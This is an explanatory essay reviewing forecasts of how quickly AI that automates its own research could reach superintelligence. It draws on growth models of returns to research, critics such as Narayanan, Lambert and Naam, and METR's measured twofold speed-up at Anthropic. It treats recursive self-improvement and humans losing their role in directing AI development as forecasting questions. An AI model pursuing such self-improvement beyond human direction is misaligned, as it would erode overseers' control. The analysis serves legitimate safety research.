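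AI research has an advantage over most sciences here, because a developer can often find out fairly quickly whether a new training method reaches the same test score with less compute. Narayanan accepts that speed and efficiency are easy to verify and that RSI might soon improve them greatly. He is more doubtful about abilities such as creativity, which developers can't improve as easily by automated trial and error because nobody has a good test for them.

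Narayanan's team gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and an open-ended machine-learning problem that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. Those researchers then judged the agents' work. Narayanan reported that the agents showed limitations in creativity and judgement, but he left the result out of his September argument because AI might overcome these limitations in the near future. His remaining worry is about similar ideas, and he thinks it is probably too early to tell whether that will hurt companies that rely on AI-led research.

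### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Narayanan treats RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four kinds of progress, none of which implies any other. People in AI often assume that RSI would lead more or less automatically to superintelligence, an assumption he calls "a little bit silly". He compares the four to the Hawaiian islands, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they get close.

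RSI can mean very different things. In a modest version, a company might have a language model suggest changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. Narayanan considers this a grander form of the automated tuning that researchers have done for years. In the most ambitious version, AI would replace the creativity of the worldwide research community. A company could announce the modest version and let the public believe it had achieved the ambitious one, so anyone dating the start of the gap would need to ask exactly which human work AI had replaced.

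He thinks that even the ambitious version would leave the main bottlenecks in place, because they lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials, for example, are the hard part of developing the cancer cures that people expect from superintelligence. They often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation removes that wait. He also thinks today's models could already transform the economy if firms could make them reliable, connect them to existing systems, supply them with professionals' unwritten knowledge and get some regulations changed. He expects all this to take a couple of decades, however capable the next model is.

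The slowness of clinical trials is a strong reason to doubt that AI will cure diseases quickly, but only a weak reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive quickly. Trials would lengthen the gap only if an AI system needed their results to get better at designing drugs, or if AI had to cure diseases before anyone would call it superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that external bottlenecks hold back the building of powerful AI as well as its deployment, but they don't estimate by how much, and most of their historical evidence concerns deployment.

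### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027* and other critics

Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he considers central to the disagreement. They replied in their guide that it isn't central for them. They argued that RSI wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. In September 2025 they also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving RSI.

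Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves RSI. In his keynote, Narayanan similarly defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as RSI occurs. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim that RSI isn't a crux. They also mean that the two men trust their framework least in the period most relevant here, after AI has taken over its own development.

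Alexander also challenged the prediction about forecasting. Human evolution didn't select for winning forecasting contests, so he sees no reason to think that people have come close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point, since they don't think biology is what limits forecasters. Unlike chess, forecasting doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation, and they believe a trained team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information in the available data. Better polls would raise the maximum accuracy for both people and AI. Alexander's argument shows that there could be room for improvement but not how much, and Narayanan and Kapoor haven't measured where the limit lies.

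A stronger objection is that AI has advantages people can't get from better tools. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several. With more compute, a system can think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. It can also take in information faster and hold far more of it in working memory, and its owners can copy it together with everything it has learned. The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together, although diminishing returns or hard limits on computing might stop it at some higher level. Nobody can copy an experienced researcher, and a person who has to approve the work of thousands of fast AI systems will slow them down. So where speed matters, people working with AI could lose Narayanan's race to AI acting alone.

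The claim that people will keep whatever work they can't specify has a different weakness, which is that a model that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to specify the task. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, and suggests that companies could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. Such recordings could capture much of Narayanan's interstitial work. The method would probably work best for things that people do often. A research director makes only a few major decisions a year and may wait years to learn whether they were right, which leaves little to record.

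Other critics argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the idea that such systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor consider many of the obstacles political or institutional. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

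When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in the essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told their new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it. The essay predicted slow effects, not slow progress in capabilities, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. That position is consistent, but it means that most evidence about AI capabilities cannot test their thesis. Narayanan's September note is easier to test, because it includes a claim about whether automation makes research itself advance faster. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an assessment of whether this was happening at Anthropic. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have responded publicly.

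## Self-improvement too weak to sustain its own acceleration

Narayanan thinks the main bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, and Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expect problems in the research itself. Lambert and Naam accept that AI already speeds up AI research and will speed it up much more. But they doubt that each improvement will help enough with the next one, so they expect the acceleration to fade before it produces superintelligence.

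### Lambert's "lossy" loop

Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion needs a loop that runs by itself, gets stronger each time round and loses no efficiency along the way. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks progress will look, in hindsight, more linear than exponential.

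One source of friction is that AI agents do best at narrow problems. An agent can already reduce a model's test loss (its error in predicting text it hasn't seen) by trying one change after another. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many measures at once. Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge in post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at something else. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the search for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

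Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He therefore expects the intuition of a few top researchers, and the time experiments take, to limit the pace of progress. He expects people to keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, but thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

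The limit on how many agents people can direct would only delay the start of the gap. Narayanan also worries that the agents' ideas are similar, a problem that could continue after the gap begins.

In a later essay, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks AI could automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model. Much of the benefit would come from running chips close to their theoretical limits, and he expects developers to use up the easy efficiency gains within a few years. He thinks none of this will make models "dramatically different in nature". In March he had worried that better optimisation wouldn't lead to new kinds of AI, such as systems that keep learning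 as they work.

If he is right, AI could take over most of today's AI research before 2030, but a breakthrough could still take a long time after that. He doesn't say how long, and his March forecast of "lossy" progress covered only the next few years.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast and expects superintelligence by 2030, disagrees that automated research is too narrow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that some easily scored tests, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, measure general ability. He adds that methods developed for a narrow purpose often spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and they first worked on reasoning models with school mathematics and simple code. These are good examples, but people made both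 discoveries, so it remains open whether an automated search would have found them.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard way to describe diminishing returns, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI, with A standing for the efficiency of the software, his model is:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant measuring each one's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, the rate rises only to about 1.4 times its previous level. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the software's growth rate halves every time its efficiency doubles, unless the number of researchers grows.

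With a fixed staff, then, progress keeps slowing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

Automated research changes this, because better software also enlarges the workforce. Ord shows the effect by setting L equal to C × A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

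growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, only A changes. Whether its growth speeds up or slows down depends on how λ compares with β, usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β and called the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves, because the larger workforce outweighs the greater difficulty of finding ideas. If r is exactly 1, growth stays at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

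Here is what that means for ten doublings of efficiency, an improvement of about a thousandfold, if duplicated work is not a problem (λ = 1):

| r | Second doubling, if the first takes 6 months | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | All ten, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 3 weeks | 2 years | 4 months |

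A low r can therefore produce a gap of decades only if progress also starts slowly. When AI takes over AI research, the workforce might suddenly become much larger, and the first doubling might take much less than six months. In Forethought's toy model, it takes one month. From that starting point, even an r of 0.7 would lead to a thousandfold improvement in under five years, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

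The time needed for a given number of doublings changes only gradually as r passes 1. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about six years with an r of 0.95 and about four with an r of 1.07. Whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration matters a great deal in the very long run, but the length of the gap depends just as much on the size of the initial boost. Any growth in the stock of chips would shorten these times.

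Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent in his version of the equation, 1 + λ − β. The difference is easy to miss when comparing papers because both put the threshold at 1. With λ at 1, a ratio of 0.7 corresponds to 0.57 in Ord's notation, and 1.5 corresponds to 1.33.

Ord notes that this model of an intelligence explosion covers only explosive growth in the amount of AI labour, meaning more researchers of the same ability. AI could also make its successors more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

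### How strong the loop is now

The table assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (the same ratio λ/β), the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient software. If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people.

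They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. One point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume, from older data, that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For the next tripling to come just as quickly, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

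Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but meeting the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain.

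The 9% could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their own speed-up, and speeding up people's tasks raises total research effort by a smaller amount, since research also depends on compute. But the 9% may understate the recent effect, because it is an average over a period in which AI went from being barely useful to writing most of the code. If the last eight points had brought all the benefit and the first eight none, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

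Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that better models add much more research labour than he had thought (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

On the same scale, the ten doublings in the table would add about 45 points, nearly three times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows how many points separate automated research from superintelligence, so the calculation doesn't directly give a forecast of the gap.

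### Why Naam thinks the loop is five to ten times too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to reach a more sceptical conclusion, that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their current pace, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

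The 9% estimate doesn't imply such a large shortfall, since it is more than half of the 15% threshold, but other figures that Cunningham and colleagues report do. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is only 2–4% per point, and the threshold is 3.5 to 7 times as high.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that starts from a company's research budget. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the budget spent on running them. If that share is a tenth, one point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold.

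That share will change as AI takes over more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running AI researchers made up half of all research spending, the loop would be at the threshold under the more favourable estimate. Under the less favourable one, reaching the threshold would require spending nearly the whole budget on running them, leaving almost nothing for experiments.

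Naam asks whether even fully autonomous research would lead to a runaway explosion, but his estimate describes a loop in which AI still does a modest part of the research. This is a serious weakness in his case, because a loop that is far too weak to sustain its own acceleration today could be several times stronger once AI does all of the research. His estimate is a reasonable argument that an explosion hasn't begun, but much weaker evidence about the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence.

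Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and isn't sure how much the question matters in practice. He thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects, with or without one.

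### Estimates of r above 1

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research, and their results gave more support to a short gap. Their central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

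*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these with other estimates of r. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate was 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Erdil and colleagues had earlier found 0.83 for computer chess. The evidence favors an r above 1 but doesn't rule out a lower value.

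Ho and Whitfill's estimates are consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. They concern what would happen if AI did all the research, whereas the 9% concerns research that people still largely direct. They do suggest, though, that the 15% threshold may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. A return of 1.26 would lower the threshold to about 12%, and a return of 1.89 would lower it to about 8%, just under the 9% estimate. That estimate is generous, so this is a poor reason to think that self-sustaining acceleration has already started. But whether the loop is too weak depends on the return to research, which researchers haven't estimated precisely.

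All these estimates come from a period when companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for experiments, so r could be lower if the stock of chips stopped growing. It could also change as AI uses up certain kinds of improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model development than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose that two processes each account for half of the compute in a training run. If AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, the run still needs about half as much compute as before, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

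The savings Lambert expects from superhuman chip engineers are mostly of this kind. They could make progress accelerate for a few years and then run out, even if r was measured at well above 1 during those years. New training methods and architectures have no such obvious ceiling, so the question is whether AI would be equally good at finding those.

### Research tasks that AI can't do

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, criticises the standard version of Jones's model for treating researchers as interchangeable. In that model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

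Progress can then come from better capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do, or from better efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one limits its speed. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, it soon produces more on the automated tasks than anyone can use, and further progress has to wait for the people doing the rest. If it takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, the same limited compute has to cover more and more work.

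How much the remaining human tasks hold back research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is zero, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, so with a tenth of the tasks left to people, research could go at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to software engineering, and computer architects call it Amdahl's law, which Lambert also cites. Tadepalli's main estimate of the elasticity is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times if there is enough AI labour to reach it. Researchers know the elasticity only roughly, and Tadepalli allows for anything from 0 to 0.83, so a few remaining human tasks could be either a severe obstacle or a fairly minor one.

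He measures how quickly AI is taking on new tasks with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of this trend that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45 for capability, far above the required 1. His estimate for efficiency, which corresponds to the usual r, is only 1.07.

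Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and his model leaves out experiment compute. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so tasks that resist automation usually did not hold progress back.

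This result assumes that the tasks that are hardest for AI are the ones that take people longest. Narayanan's "interstitial" work may not fit that pattern. Deciding whether a surprising result deserves a follow-up might take a researcher ten minutes, yet be harder to automate than a month of programming. If AI research contains many such tasks, people will remain necessary for longer than the time-horizon trend implies.

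Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also disputes the trend itself. He compared the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google to the lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Tadepalli's calculation depends only on how fast the horizon grows, so that difference alone wouldn't affect it. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. For capability growth to become too slow in Tadepalli's model, the doubling time would have to rise from 131 days to about 450. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether it has risen that much.

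Most of this concerns the period before the gap. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model is unsuited to fully automated research, because it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks. Once people have no tasks left, only the efficiency condition matters. Tasks that are hard to automate could still slow progress early in the gap if a company reached the AI Futures Project's SAR milestone while its staff were still contributing to some of the work.

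### Data that could settle the question

Almost everyone in this debate asks for better data, much of which only AI companies have. Data on how fast algorithms become more efficient would help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions for an explosion hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

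Published estimates of this rate vary widely. One, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, is about 9% a year. Others are around threefold a year, and Ho has estimated tenfold for the entire process of developing a model. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because they have had little reliable information since 2024 about how much compute companies use to train their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish those figures.

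They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. The last item matters particularly for judging Naam's argument, because the strength of the loop depends on it, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since provided some related information, including the company's use of AI agents relative to its labour costs, how its researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score on its own version of the ECI.

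Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to check which tasks resist automation. Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring companies to report such measures in a standard form to officials and independent auditors.

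Some of the missing numbers would require experiments. A company could find out whether researchers or compute matter more by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of each and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how extra capability affects research productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much research each group completed. Repeating the trial with every release would show whether the gain per ECI point was approaching 15%.

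## The case for a short gap and the speed-up measured at Anthropic

People who expect a short gap mostly accept that experiments and easy ideas will still be scarce once AI systems do the research. But they think a workforce far larger and faster than any human one, and soon more capable, would find ways to manage with fewer of both. For years they could support this only with models and analogies. In November 2026 METR gave them a measurement when it estimated how much AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic.

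### A workforce that works around shortages

Chan and colleagues estimate that a company with a few thousand human researchers could run the equivalent of millions of automated ones on chips it already owns. If numbers were their only advantage, most of them might have to wait for the same chips. But they would also think much faster than people, and could use the extra thinking time to waste less compute. A researcher with the equivalent of several months to prepare an experiment can find a bug that would have ruined it, or work out that a much smaller test would answer the same question. If each new model is also better than the last at judging which experiments are worth running, the company learns more from the same chips with each model.

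Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought tried to estimate how far this could go in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold compute fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software, and better software enlarges the research workforce.

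The outcome depends on how much faster software improves as soon as the AI systems take over, on the returns to research effort (r), and on how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Nobody knows any of these precisely, so Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges they found plausible.

They measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting progress from both extra compute and better software. They estimated a chance of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. They warn that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence these figures.

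Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half is close to Davidson and Houlden's 20% case. But Davidson and Houlden also allow for a low r and for software approaching its limits, so their model gives roughly a 40% chance that no single year would bring at least three years' progress. Even three years of progress in one year might not be enough to get from automated research to superintelligence.

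### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far of whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, starting on August 12 and finishing on October 29, and put in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

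METR had unusual access to information from Anthropic. It lists what it received in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026): benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

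The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR combined this with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The well-specified tasks mostly have clear answers, and Lorica points out that the finding may not carry over to messier work.

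METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

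Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That evidence might not have settled the question, since METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations and says Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

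Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was not far from METR's. The company's public risk report in August had put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

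That difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

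METR's finding weakens Narayanan's argument that companies could automate much of their research without speeding up progress. At Anthropic, people still direct most of the research, yet progress on benchmarks seems to have sped up considerably.

### Why a 1.7-fold speed-up needs much more than 1.7-fold productivity

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI measurement is about 0.7.

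Making every researcher 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect. Models improve through both more training compute and better software, and researchers mainly affect the software. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

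Researchers also need experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which research labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Making software improve 2.4 times as fast therefore takes about 5.8 times as much labour. Making researchers 1.7 times as productive would make software improve 1.3 times as fast and speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15.

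Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes about four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to around ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to give researchers more and more help to maintain the new pace. She compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes outside. This would be more useful than hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

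Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the informal reports of Anthropic's employees, who say internal models make them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is encouraging, though people tend to be bad at estimating such effects. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Even a much smaller gain would have surprised some close observers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes its writer's promise to shorten his timelines radically if a fourfold gain turned out to be real.

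### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecast

The AI Futures Project had not expected such a speed-up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Even his version of their model, which gave the highest probability, put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. Judging by the measured speed-up, real progress was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

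In November, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of dating SAR again:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
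| Use a toy model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Based on these dates, the authors forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They call for a pause because they don't think companies are on track to align such a system.

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent, since several depend on data about the same company over the same year. The earliest date also comes from an awkward procedure in which Lifland and colleagues discarded every run of their model that didn't match METR's result, leaving a small and previously unlikely set of futures to forecast from. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later because the remaining runs accelerated less sharply. They looked for the reason their model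 had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A model that assigned so little probability to the present situation is an unreliable guide to the next year, though it erred by predicting too little acceleration.

Anthropic's figures show that the share of research work Claude could lead had reached 26% by August and was rising by about five percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach 100% around November 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly thinks that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year.

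Progress on related benchmarks makes the trend believable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

But a straight line is a guess about the hardest tasks based on the easiest ones, and a person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads. The line could therefore reach 100% while the company still needed its researchers, so the gap would not yet have begun.

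Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks SAR is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He warns that when progress grows exponentially, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast a long way. He was surprised that METR's finding surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

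### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models were much less useful at work because they couldn't learn as people do. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) than to the AI Futures Project's higher standard.

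Patel cites METR's assessment, but AI's progress in mathematics did more to change his mind. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or opening up new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved the prize problem without doing either.

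He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and it can find out without a theory of why. Patel argues that persistence and broad knowledge of neighbouring fields can therefore produce important discoveries. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before the 2017 paper, many researchers knew about attention, the transformer's central mechanism for passing information across a long text.

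That example supports Patel only partly. Someone still had to recognise which of many available ideas belonged together, which is much easier in hindsight. A large automated workforce might make up for poorer judgement by trying far more combinations, if it had enough compute to test them.

One commenter who uses AI every day at work objected that they were seeing nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, but he argued that they don't need to be good at most jobs before they can do machine-learning research. Once they can do that research, he thinks, they could make as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and the models at the end of that year would be much more general.

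GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so he is predicting about six years of progress in one. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the chance of that is between 20% and 60%. It would also be three times the pace METR measured. Full automation might well bring that further speed-up, but the measurement at Anthropic doesn't show that it will.

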